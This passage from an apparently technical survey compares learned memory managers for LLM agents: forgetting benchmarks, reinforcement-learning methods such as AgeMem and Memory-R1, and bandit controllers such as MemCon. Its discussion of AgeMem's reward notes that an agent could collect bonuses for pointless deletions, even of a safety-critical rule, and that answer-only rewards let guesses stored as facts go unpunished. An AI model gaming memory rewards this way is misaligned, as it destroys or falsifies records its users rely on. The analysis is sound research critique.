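| Two identifiers begin alike | 82% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| The new fact uses different words from the old | 82% | 82% | 0% | 82% |
| A negated fact resembles its opposite | 95% | 90%* | 52% | 95% |
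| Dated facts replace one another | 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Two people share an attribute and one must go | 88% | Cannot attempt | 92% | 100% |
| One record holds two facts and one must change | 0% | 0% | 8% | 78% |
| The same identifier appears in another format | 5% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| The same name appears in another script | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A fact changes several times | 92% | 92% | 10% | 92% |
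| All 385 cases | 63.4% | 56.9% | 43.6% | 91.7% |

*A-MEM has no release command. Starred figures cover only the cases it could attempt, while its total counts the other 75 as failures.

Code alone passed at least 82% of the cases in seven of the ten categories, but that depends on careful code. A simple database rule that deletes every record containing the given text passed only 28% of the cases with similar identifiers, because an instruction to delete transaction 12345 also removed 123456.

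Code that searches for exact words fails when the same thing appears in a different form, such as a phone number with and without dashes, or a name in Korean script and its romanised spelling. Both systems with a model at write time passed all of these cases. Letta, the successor to MemGPT, also passed all of them in a set-up that matched records only by embedding, so these cases may not need a language model. Letta and A-MEM both scored zero on identifiers that begin alike, probably because loose matching finds "alice@x" however someone writes it, but also finds "alice.smith@x".

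Neither code nor a model at write time could change one fact in a record that held two. Suppose the assistant had saved the day-1 message "Staging is at address A, and nobody runs migrations on production" as a single record. Replacing that record on day 5 would also delete the ban on migrations. A model call at the forget command solved 78% of these cases in Lethe and 85% in LangGraph, another memory store, by rewriting the record to keep the part that still held. Yang also credits this model call with handling identifiers that begin alike, but Lethe's code alone did slightly better on those.

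Letting a model decide updates can make a memory system less accurate, as it did in Yang's test of Mem0. Mem0 passed 68.3% of all cases with its model switched off and 43.6% with it on. On cases with dated facts, its pass rate fell from 100% to 8%. The model tended to link the new fact to the old one and keep both. Yang used DeepSeek-V3, but Mem0's developers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4o-mini, so Mem0 may do better in its usual configuration.

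How well the forget-time approach works also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 raised Lethe's score by 28 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B raised it by 13 but sharply lowered its score on dated facts. Llama-3.1-70B didn't return its plans in the required format, so the system fell back on code. With DeepSeek-V3, a full run of 385 cases cost about $0.17 and took about 2.3 seconds per case, compared with 0.07 seconds for the code alone.

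DeepSeek-V3 also drafted 253 of the 385 cases, which might have made them easier for it, but adding the model raised Lethe's score on the 132 cases that people wrote too, from 53.0% to 97.0%. On 77 further cases, written later by four outside contributors, the score rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%. Both versions failed all the outsiders' cases that had two facts in one record. Yang attributes some of the other failures on the outsiders' cases to the scoring or to the wording of commands. For instance, an instruction to forget someone's "primary browser" matched all three browsers on record, and the systems deleted every one. The 91.7% is therefore probably too high for commands from people who don't know how the system works.

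Yang's script specifies when every system should forget and roughly what, but the coding assistant gets no such command. On day 5 it reads an ordinary message about a new staging address, and something has to recognise that an old record is now false before any of these methods can help.

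## Training one policy for all operations with reinforcement learning

Nobody tells the coding assistant on day 1 that the production ban will matter a week later, or on day 5 that one of its records has become false. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to notice such moments. MemAgent and MEM1 use it for a small memory inside the working context. AgeMem and Memory-R1 use it for a memory store, and AgeMem trains one model on all the memory operations together.

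### Memory as a series of decisions

Yu and colleagues, who built AgeMem, describe the agent's situation at step $t$ as a state with three parts:

$$s_t = (C_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T})$$

$C_t$ is the working context, $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory store and $\mathcal{T}$ is the task. The model chooses an action $a_t$, either ordinary text or a call to a memory tool, with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The whole sequence of states and actions, $\tau$, is one attempt at the task. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest average reward:

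$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

When one policy handles all operations, saving a note is an output like any other, so training can raise or lower its probability as it can for a word in an answer.

The model reads only $C_t$, so it has to act without knowing everything in the store. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a partially observable decision process, the standard term for making decisions with incomplete information. The reward $R(\tau)$ also arrives only when the attempt ends, with zero for every earlier step, which makes it hard to tell which steps contributed to the result (the credit assignment problem).

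### How GRPO assigns credit

Both AgeMem and Memory-R1 use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO needs no second network. Like MemAgent's credit rule, it compares several attempts at the same task, but it also divides by the spread of their rewards:

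$$A^{(k)} = \frac{r^{(k)} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ is the reward of attempt $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result $A^{(k)}$ is the attempt's advantage.

Suppose the coding assistant goes through its eight days four times, with these invented rewards:

| Attempt | What the assistant saved | Reward | Advantage |
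|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ban, the new staging address and a note about a renamed variable | 0.9 | +1.41 |
| 2 | The ban | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | The new staging address | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.1 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.4^2 + 0 + 0 + 0.4^2)/4} \approx 0.28$, so the best attempt gets $0.4/0.28 \approx 1.41$. (AgeMem's pseudocode divides by $K-1$ instead of the number of attempts $K$, which would give ±1.22 and leave the order unchanged.)

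AgeMem then copies each attempt's advantage to all of its earlier steps, and adjusts the model to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

As in MEM1's training, $\rho_t$ is the probability of the step under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. The objective improves when $\rho_t$ rises for steps with a positive advantage and falls for steps with a negative one. The second term penalises moving too far from a fixed reference copy of the model.

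Every step of an attempt gets the same value, although Yu and colleagues call the method "step-wise" GRPO. In attempt 1, saving the ban and saving the note about the renamed variable both get +1.41. As with MemAgent's rewrites, these errors in assigning credit average out only over many tasks.

GRPO compares attempts only with one another, so if every attempt forgets the ban, they all get the same low reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about the ban from that task. GRPO can strengthen a habit the model already shows occasionally, but it can't teach the model to save standing rules if the model never does so.

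### One attempt in three stages

AgeMem gives its model six tools. Add, update and delete change the memory store. The other three change the working context. Retrieve copies records into it, summarise condenses part of it, and filter removes messages that resemble a description the model writes. To update or delete a record, the model must first retrieve it and read its identifier.

Each training attempt runs through three stages:

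1. The agent has a casual conversation in which useful facts come up. It hasn't seen the question that it will have to answer, and it may save whatever it likes.
2. The harness clears the working context but keeps the store. It then sends five distracting messages, which another language model wrote to sound natural but have nothing to do with the question.
3. The harness asks the question, and the agent searches its store and answers.

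The harness clears the context after the conversation, so to answer, the agent has to get the useful facts from the store.

Du's survey describes the training as a supervised warm-up on demonstrations of memory use, followed by reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and then GRPO with denser credit for individual memory actions. But in Yu and colleagues' own account there is no warm-up, each attempt includes all the stages, and a single reward at the end of the attempt covers them all.

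All the training tasks come from HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The dataset marks the supporting facts for each question, and these supply the conversation in the first stage. This makes the first stage easier than the coding assistant's day 1, because saving nearly everything is a good strategy and the irrelevant messages arrive only later. The coding assistant has to pick out the ban from dozens of routine messages that arrive with it.

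Yu and colleagues write that the agent doesn't see the question until the final stage, but their pseudocode includes it in the state from the start, so it is slightly unclear whether the agent has the question in the first stage. If it does, that stage is a much weaker test of foresight.

### What the reward counts

AgeMem's reward combines the quality of the answer with several measures of how the agent handled its memory:

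$$R(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{task}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{context}} + \tfrac{1}{3}R_{\text{memory}} + P$$

The context and memory terms each average three measures.

| Term | What earns it | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A language model grades the answer from 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Context | A short context at the time of answering | 0.11 |
| Context | Any call to a tool that shrinks the context before it overflows | 0.11 |
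| Context | Key names and dates from the question still in the context | 0.11 |
| Memory | A high share of saved records that a model rates as useful for the question | 0.11 |
| Memory | Any update or deletion | 0.11 |
| Memory | Retrieved records that a model rates as relevant to the question | 0.11 |

$P$ subtracts 1 if the agent takes too many turns and 0.5 if its context overflows. An attempt that gives no answer gets −1 for the task.

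Yu and colleagues call the task reward dominant, but with equal weights a perfect answer adds 0.33, while one deletion and one early summary together add 0.22 whether or not they are useful. Du warns that learned forgetting could delete safety-critical information. An agent that deleted the production ban, for example, would still collect the maintenance bonus and would lose reward only if the final question depended on the ban.

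AgeMem's reward has a term for summarising before the context is full, so the policy's use of this strategy is not much of a discovery, although Du also presents it as a non-obvious strategy that learned policies discover.

### AgeMem's results

Yu and colleagues tested the trained model on HotpotQA and four benchmarks not used in training: household chores in a simulated home (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), planning puzzles (PDDL) and following instructions on a grid (BabyAI). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B as success rates or comparable scores out of 100.

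| Memory | ALFWorld | SciWorld | PDDL | BabyAI | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.16 | 13.80 | 10.15 | 50.80 | 38.36 | 28.05 |
| AgeMem's tools, no training | 37.90 | 28.67 | 8.87 | 46.34 | 45.36 | 33.43 |
| A-MEM | 34.68 | 28.06 | 18.39 | 58.82 | 43.95 | 36.78 |
| Mem0 | 37.49 | 26.99 | 13.96 | 60.58 | 46.66 | 37.14 |
| AgeMem, trained | 41.07 | 35.55 | 17.31 | 61.42 | 54.44 | 41.96 |

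On PDDL and BabyAI, the untrained model did worse with AgeMem's six memory tools than with no memory, and its average was below Mem0's. Training raised the average by 8.5 points, putting AgeMem 4.8 points ahead of Mem0, but A-MEM still did better on PDDL.

Most of this gain does not depend on having one policy for everything. Yu and colleagues gave three older memory systems the same context tools and the same kind of training as AgeMem, and their averages on ALFWorld, SciWorld and HotpotQA rose from between 34.7 and 37.1 to between 40.7 and 41.7. AgeMem averaged 43.7, so the unified design added two or three points.

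Training also changed how often the models used each tool. The table gives average calls per HotpotQA question.

| Tool | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.92 | 1.64 | 2.49 | 2.64 |
| Update | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Delete | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Retrieve | 2.31 | 1.95 | 4.62 | 4.35 |
| Summarise | 1.08 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Filter | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

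Before training, Qwen2.5-7B saved fewer than one record per question on average. After training, it saved more records and searched less, and Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in searches to better records.

The other changes are harder to interpret. Facts from Wikipedia rarely go out of date in the middle of a question, so the new updates and deletions may be due more to the bonus than to any need for them. The two models' use of summaries moved in opposite directions and ended close to one per question, and one early call is enough to earn the context bonus.

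Yu and colleagues also trained both models with the task reward alone. They rated memory quality by having a language model compare the saved records with HotpotQA's supporting facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, task reward only | Full reward | Qwen3-4B, task reward only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA score | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.555 |
| Memory quality | 0.479 | 0.533 | 0.415 | 0.605 |

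For Qwen2.5-7B, the extra reward terms improved both the answers and the records. Qwen3-4B had already scored 0.545 without any training, so training on the task reward alone barely improved its answers. The full reward improved its records by nearly half but its answers by less than a point. Some improvement in the records was to be expected, because the quality rating resembles one of the reward terms. Even so, the gap shows that good answers and good records can be only loosely connected, and that a reward based on answers alone might do little for the records.

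The connection is loose partly because a model can answer some questions without its records. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.36 on HotpotQA with no memory, presumably because it had learned many of the facts in its original training. In such cases the model answers correctly even with bad notes, and GRPO reinforces writing those notes.

### Training a manager and a reader separately

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which came out some months before AgeMem, splits the work between two models. A memory manager maintains the store, and an answer agent reads it. For each new fact, the manager chooses one of Mem0's four operations: add, update, delete or no change.

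Memory-R1's main example is a mistake by an untrained memory manager. In a conversation from LoCoMo, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction. It deleted two records about Buddy and added one about Scout, so the store mentioned only one dog. After training, the manager made a single update that named both dogs.

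In another conversation, a woman who loves turtles says she is allergic to them. The untrained manager deleted the record that she finds turtles peaceful, although both facts can be true. The trained manager kept the record and added the allergy. A manager that makes this kind of mistake might also delete the production ban when someone asks for one exception to it.

The training set-up shortens the delay between a decision and its reward. Each example combines a temporary store built from the preceding conversation, one new turn, and the questions linked to that turn. The manager tries several operations on the same store, and a frozen answer agent answers the questions from each resulting store. The reward is 1 if an answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. No person has to label the right operation, but the manager gets little practice with mistakes that cause harm only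 many operations later.

Yan, Yang and colleagues then freeze the manager and train the answer agent. The harness fetches 60 records, and the agent lists the ones it considers relevant before it answers. The researchers use 152 questions from LoCoMo for training and 1,307 for testing. In the table, F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the judge is a language model.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: F1 | Judge | Qwen2.5-7B: F1 | Judge |
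|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Copying GPT-5's decisions | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 41.1 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

Training clearly beat prompting for models of this size. Reinforcement learning itself matters less than the paper's title suggests, because training only to imitate GPT-5 came within 0.4 judge points of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B and gave higher judge scores than PPO with both models. Most of StateLM's gain also came from imitation.

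The choice of reward also affected how the trained model wrote its answers. When Yan, Yang and colleagues rewarded the answer agent with the judge's score instead of exact matches, the judge's score rose from 57.5 to 63.6 and F1 fell from 41.1 to 33.7. Both models correctly answered a question about whether two people had studied together, but the one trained on exact matches wrote "Yes" and the one trained on the judge's score wrote a full sentence of explanation.

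### When attempts stop sharing a memory

GRPO compares attempts as if they had all faced the same situation. With a memory store, the situations soon differ, because the agent writes different records in each attempt and then has to work from them.

Suppose attempt A saves the ban on day 1 and attempt B doesn't. On day 5, both correctly update the staging address. On day 8, B runs the migration on production and fails, so GRPO lowers the probability of everything B did, including its correct update on day 5.

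Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, address this by adding short reruns to the full attempts. (The first author also led *Memory-R1*, so this is a successor from the same group and not an independent check.) Their procedure works as follows:

1. The model goes through all the sessions several times, and the training program scores the final stores.
2. The program picks some sessions at random. For each, it restores the store as one attempt had left it just before that session, and has the model repeat the session several times.
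3. It scores each repeat on the questions whose evidence lies in that session, and compares the repeats only with one another.

All the repeats start from the same store, so any difference in their scores comes from what the model did in that session. The full attempts are still necessary because a later session can ruin a record that looked fine when the model wrote it.

The model also starts with conversations of up to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and then 32. The table compares versions of the training on LoCoMo, with Qwen2.5-7B managing the memory.

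| Training | F1 | Required evidence missing from the store |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Without the reruns (ordinary GRPO) | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Without the gradual increase in length | 24.1 | 46.5% |

Fairer comparisons helped, but the order of the training tasks mattered far more. When training began with 32 sessions, F1 peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, while the share of missing evidence rose above 70%. Early mistakes filled the stores with bad records, and the model then had to train on the results.

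*Memory-R2* also trains the step that extracts facts from the conversation. With an untrained 7B model answering the questions, training the memory side alone raised F1 from 26.4 to 45.2. In *Memory-R1*, much of the gain came from training the answer agent, which raised the judge's score from 47.8 to 62.7. A manager that only edits facts extracted by another component probably has less room to improve the result.

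### Rewarding records that no question tests

The systems so far learn what to store largely from questions. If no training question concerns a fact, saving it doesn't increase the reward for the answer and may even reduce the total. *Memory-R2*, for example, subtracts points when the store grows beyond a set size. Such facts can still matter later, when the agent has to write a summary or follow a rule that nobody asks about.

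Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-Mem*, add a reward that needs no question. They score a new record $m_t$ by the information it shares with the current session $C_t$, beyond what the existing records already cover:

$$r_t = I\big(C_t;\, m_t \mid M_{t-1}\big)$$

They estimate this quantity, the conditional mutual information, from embeddings. The program takes the embeddings of the session and the new record, subtracts from each the part that it can reconstruct from nearby stored records, and measures the cosine similarity between the remainders. For the session the remainder is

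$$u = c - \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $c$ is the session's embedding and $v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th nearby record. The program chooses the weights $w_i$ that make the remainder as small as possible, with a slight penalty on large weights to keep the calculation stable. An update earns the new record's score minus the old one's, which should discourage replacing a detailed record with a poorer one.

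On this measure the production ban could earn credit on day 1 because it is new to the store. So could the note about the renamed variable, though, since novelty isn't importance. The results with Qwen3-4B on LongMemEval show the difference:

| Reward in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No training | 53.3% |
| Questions only | 56.5% |
| New information only | 45.0% |
| Both | 67.0% |

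Rewarding only new information made the model worse than no training, and rewarding only answers helped only slightly. Rewarding both worked much better than either alone. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) and *All-in-One Memory* (2026) also reward individual memory operations.

*CMI-Mem* also reports one of the few comparisons that include Memory-R1 and were run by a group other than its developers. Qwen3.7-Max, a large commercial model, answered the questions and graded the answers for every system. The last two rows use CMI-Mem's memory design with larger models that were given instructions but no memory training.

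| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10 search of the raw conversation | 49.3 | 50.5 | 30.7 |
| Mem0 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| Memory-R1, 4B model | 62.7 | 60.8 | 42.3 |
| CMI-Mem, 4B model | 72.1 | 67.0 | 46.2 |
| Prompted DeepSeek-V4-flash | 71.0 | 83.0 | 51.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3.7-Max | 72.4 | 82.5 | 49.1 |

Memory-R1 still clearly outperformed Mem0 and plain search, which supports the original claims. Memory-R1's LoCoMo score and two of Mem0's scores come from an earlier paper. On LongMemEval, however, the large prompted models scored about 16 points higher than the best small trained model.

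An 8-billion-parameter version of CMI-Mem beat the prompted models on MemoryAgentBench, 56.7 to 51.3. The whole lead comes from one of the benchmark's four categories, selective forgetting, where it scored 66 against 36. Wang, Zhao and colleagues caution that scores in this category depend partly on the answering model, which sometimes ignored stored facts that contradicted its own knowledge.

The tests did not include AgeMem. *MemFactory* (2026) should make Memory-R1 and MemAgent easier to reproduce, since it puts both in one code base.

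### The rules that remain

Yu and colleagues present AgeMem as replacing handcrafted heuristics with a learnable mechanism. It does replace some. No rule sets when the trained model should save, update or summarise, and the model writes its own search queries. But developers still fixed a good deal by hand:

| Decision | AgeMem | Memory-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| How records come back | Similarity search, usually 3 to 5 records | Similarity search, 60 records |
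| What the model can do | Six tools | Four operations |
| What filtering removes | Messages with a similarity above 0.6 | No such step; the answer agent selects records |
| What counts as success | Seven measures and two penalties, with hand-set weights | An exact match with the correct answer |

Some of these settings have little effect. AgeMem's HotpotQA score stayed between 0.524 and 0.551 for filter thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8. The number of records retrieved may matter more, because a record that the search misses can't affect the answer, however well the model managed the store. *MemComposer* (2026) makes the same criticism of Memory-R1 and similar methods, which learn to handle records one at a time but still return a fixed number of them.

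Most of the old rules have moved into the reward. A developer who once wrote "summarise before the context fills up" in the harness now awards the model 0.11 points for doing so. Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly describe AgeMem as handcrafted rules turned into reward signals. This helps because the model can break a rule when the answer earns more reward than following the rule would. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes deliberately using a readable, hand-designed memory policy as the starting point for a trained manager or as part of its reward.

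A reward for the final answer also leaves out things that developers may care about. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, warns that writing to a memory store can make errors and sensitive information permanent. An answer-only reward penalises such a record only if it leads to a wrong answer. If the coding assistant saves a guess as a confirmed fact and the guess happens to be right, it gets the same reward as it would for saving a checked fact.

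The models are also small. Memory-R1's have 3 to 14 billion parameters, AgeMem's have 4 and 7 billion, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained none above 8 billion. It is unclear whether this training would help the strongest current models, and the LongMemEval scores of the prompted models suggest that there would be less to gain.

### How far the training carries over

These models improve on tasks outside their training, which is the best argument that they learn something general. The table shows how many points AgeMem's training added to the same model with the same tools.

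| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | +9.1 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +3.2 | +11.0 |
| SciWorld | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| PDDL | +8.4 | +7.6 |
| BabyAI | +15.1 | +15.1 |

Both models improved on all four benchmarks they had never trained on, which memorised answers can't easily explain. Qwen3-4B's results are strange, though, because it gained almost nothing on the questions it had trained on and between 8 and 15 points on everything else. If the training had mainly taught it which facts to keep, its scores on the fact-based questions should have risen most.

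Much of the gain seems more likely to have come from general habits, such as calling tools in the right format and not running out of turns, which matter more in a long game than in a short question. Qwen2.5-7B's results also fit this explanation, since its largest gain was on BabyAI, where using the tools without training had hurt performance. Yu and colleagues didn't test the effect of these habits separately from that of better judgement about memory.

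Memory-R1 was tested on a task closer to its training task, and its results were less consistent. Training only on LoCoMo raised Llama-3.1-8B's judge score on LongMemEval from 44.2 to 55.4. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.2 to 57.8 with GRPO but lowered it to 47.4 with PPO. These tests used the easier "oracle" version of LongMemEval, which includes only the sessions that contain the evidence. *Memory-R2*, trained on two conversations, raised F1 on the same version from 27.9 to 50.6.

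The benefit of training can disappear when the type of task changes. In one part of MemoryAgentBench, a system must classify new examples using labelled ones it saw earlier, so it needs the exact examples. A 4B model that Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained on LongMemEval with question-based rewards scored 4.2% on this part, while CMI-Mem scored 83.6%. Some of that gap comes from CMI-Mem's design, which links each record to the original conversation. But training a model to write down answers to factual questions doesn't teach it to keep labelled examples word for word.

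The coding assistant's week differs even more from HotpotQA, because it never includes a question about the ban. Yu and colleagues' proposed next steps include long-running dialogue with real users and training tasks with a richer structure than HotpotQA's.

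## Small learned controllers outside the language model

AgeMem and Memory-R1 change the language model's parameters, which developers usually can't do when they use a commercial model through an API. These developers can instead train a much smaller, separate controller, such as a table of numbers or a formula with a few weights, to choose the memory operations.

Several of these controllers treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it, so each play is a choice between the machine that has paid best so far and one that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the best machine also depends on the situation. Bandit methods don't model how a choice affects later situations, so they need far less data than full reinforcement learning.

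### How MemCon chooses an operation

MemCon, by Jiang and colleagues, wraps an existing memory store and decides how the agent uses it during a task. The main experiments use G-Memory, a store that links past task attempts in a graph and keeps general rules drawn from them.

MemCon first reduces the situation to eight features:

- the type of goal
- the stage of the task (before step 8, steps 8 to 17, or later)
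- whether the agent has just repeated an action
- how many objects it holds
- how many places it has visited
- the size of the memory store
- whether the store has a plan for this type of goal
- whether the agent has already attempted more than 15 tasks

It rounds the counts, so stores of 20 and 29 records look the same. ALFWorld's household chores produced 312 distinct situations.

For each situation, MemCon keeps an estimate of the reward that each of nine actions will bring. Developers set the starting values by hand.

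| Action | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Retrieve past tasks and rules, in one of four sizes (from 1 task and 2 rules to 3 tasks and 8 rules) | +0.5 |
| Add a plan that worked before on this type of goal | +0.3 |
| Search again, asking for an alternative approach | +0.1 |
| Consolidate the store | 0 |
| Prune the store | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | −0.2 |

MemCon then applies the upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for bandit problems:

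$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(\phi, a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\phi)}{N_a(\phi)}} \right]$$

$Q(\phi, a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $\phi$, $N(\phi)$ is the number of decisions MemCon has made in that situation, and $N_a(\phi)$ is how many of them were action $a$. The second term is a bonus for actions that MemCon has seldom tried. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus and is 1.4 when the agent runs on GPT-4.1-mini. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so MemCon tries all nine actions in a situation before it compares them.

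Suppose MemCon has made 40 decisions in one situation and has these estimates, which are made up for illustration. The other five actions account for 20 of the decisions and score lower.

| Action | Estimate | Times tried | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse a plan | 0.95 | 8 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Retrieve 2 tasks and 5 rules | 0.70 | 6 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Search again | 0.40 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
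| Prune the store | −0.10 | 3 | 1.55 | 1.45 |

MemCon searches again, although reusing a plan has the highest estimate, because three tries are too few to rule the second search out.

The reward arrives when the task ends. Success earns 1 point plus up to 0.3 for finishing quickly, and failure at the 30-step limit costs 0.5. If the agent succeeds in 12 steps, the reward is $1 + 0.3 \times (1 - 12/30) = 1.18$. MemCon moves each estimate part of the way toward the reward:

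$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\left[\gamma^{m} r - Q\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $m$ is the number of memory decisions later in the task, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the second search was the last memory decision, its estimate rises from 0.40 to about 0.52. MemCon gives early decisions less credit, whereas GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. The first of twelve decisions would get a credit of only 0.37, even if it found the fact the task depended on. However, the situation includes the stage of the task, so MemCon mostly compares early choices with other early choices.

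### MemCon's results

Jiang and colleagues compared MemCon with nine other memory designs, which they adapted to a shared set-up instead of running the original systems. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, PDDL, ScienceWorld (SciWorld), trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions that require navigating websites (WebWalkerQA), and a mixed test of web search, tools and documents (GAIA). The table gives success rates with GPT-6 Luna in one of three harnesses. MemoryBank had the highest average among the alternatives.

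| Benchmark | No memory | G-Memory, fixed settings | MemoryBank | MemCon with G-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 69.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 91.0 |
| PDDL | 68.0 | 73.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 72.0 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| TriviaQA | 78.5 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 21.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| GAIA | 32.1 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

MemCon averaged 71.0 and 69.5 in the other two harnesses, compared with 66.6 and 66.7 for the best alternative. With the older GPT-4.1-mini, it beat G-Memory by 2.6 to 4.2 points and used 11% to 24% fewer input tokens.

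The gains on interactive tasks are convincing, but those on GAIA are not. G-Memory with fixed settings did worse there than no memory, so most of MemCon's gain only made up for that loss. It answered two more of the 165 questions correctly than the agent without memory. Each score in the table comes from a single run. In a five-run comparison with GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon's lead on ALFWorld was clear (67.9% against 59.7%), while its lead on GAIA was not statistically significant.

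The bandit produced 5.2 of those 8.2 points on ALFWorld. The rest came from plan templates and a hand-written rule for handling one object at a time in tasks that involve two.

Jiang and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini control the same store itself, as in MemGPT. It reached 63.4% on ALFWorld, better than fixed settings but worse than MemCon. They didn't repeat this with a stronger model, which might well control the store better.

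MemCon settled after about 30 ALFWorld tasks with its developers' starting values, 52 with all starting values at zero, and 68 with their signs reversed. Success over the first 30 tasks was 46.7% with the developers' values and 26.7% with the reversed ones, compared with 43.3% for the store with fixed settings. A controller already trained on ALFWorld settled on ScienceWorld in 17 tasks instead of 34.

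The paper doesn't define what counts as settling. Thirty tasks of at most 30 steps allow about 900 decisions, but trying all nine actions once in each of the 312 situations would take 2,808. Much of the table must therefore still be incomplete when MemCon settles, and the developers' starting values probably guide many of its choices.

The benefit of consolidating and pruning appeared only in a longer run of 400 tasks. Over the last 100 tasks, MemCon succeeded on 64% with these actions and 56% without them, and the store held 176 rules instead of 398. MemCon used them more often as the store grew, but its update rule credits an action only with the result of the current task, so it can't have learned that pruning helps later ones. Crediting actions with the results of later tasks as well raised success over the whole run only from 56.8% to 57.3%.

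### Formulas instead of tables

MemCon's table treats situations as unrelated, so experience in one doesn't inform the estimates for a similar one. LinUCB, a related method, predicts each action's value from the features of the situation. For each action $a$ it computes a set of weights

$$\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

where $A_a$ summarises the situations in which the controller has tried the action and $b_a$ summarises the rewards that followed. Multiplying the features by these weights gives the predicted value, and a bonus for uncertainty again encourages exploration.

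*PYTHALAB-MERA* (2026) uses LinUCB, a bandit algorithm, with 16 features to choose which evidence from past work, such as a similar failure or structurally similar code, enters a coding model's prompt. The paper argues that a bandit fits because there are few actions and one project has too few records to train a language model. *LIMBO* (2026) uses the same method to set a memory and computing budget before each task, predicting accuracy and cost separately.

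*Learning When to Remember* (2026) describes a contextual bandit that can also decline to use memories that look unsafe, or ask for feedback first. If the coding assistant's search on day 8 returned both staging addresses, asking the team would be sensible.

### Learning which records to keep

Other small controllers score individual records. In *Learning What to Remember*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one called OSL-MR to decide which records stay in a store with a fixed token budget. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units. Its inputs include a record's age, length and author, the number of words it shares with the current question, and a hand-made score that combines such signals. The network estimates the chance that the record contains evidence for an answer, and the harness keeps the highest-scoring records that fit the budget.

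The network is trained on conversations in which the evidence for each question is already marked. It then stays fixed, and in use it is not given the answers or the marked evidence. In the tests, a record the controller drops is unavailable for later questions. The table shows the share of the evidence each method kept.

| Method | LoCoMo, 32 tokens | LoCoMo, 128 tokens | LongMemEval, 256 tokens | LongMemEval, 1,024 tokens |
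|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent records | 3.2% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| *Generative Agents* scoring | 3.5% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 31.2% |
| Hand-made score alone | 10.4% | 40.1% | 31.9% | 54.2% |
| OSL-MR | 14.3% | 56.1% | 61.7% | 80.9% |

OSL-MR also wasted less space. With a budget of 128 tokens on LoCoMo, about a fifth of the records it kept were evidence, compared with a twentieth for the hand-made score. But the budgets are tiny, since 128 tokens is roughly a hundred words and a real store can hold millions. Kang and colleagues also measured only whether the evidence was kept, and did not have a model answer the questions.

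OSL-MR is given the current question before it decides what to keep, so part of its success comes from retrieval. On day 1, the coding assistant has no question to guide that decision.

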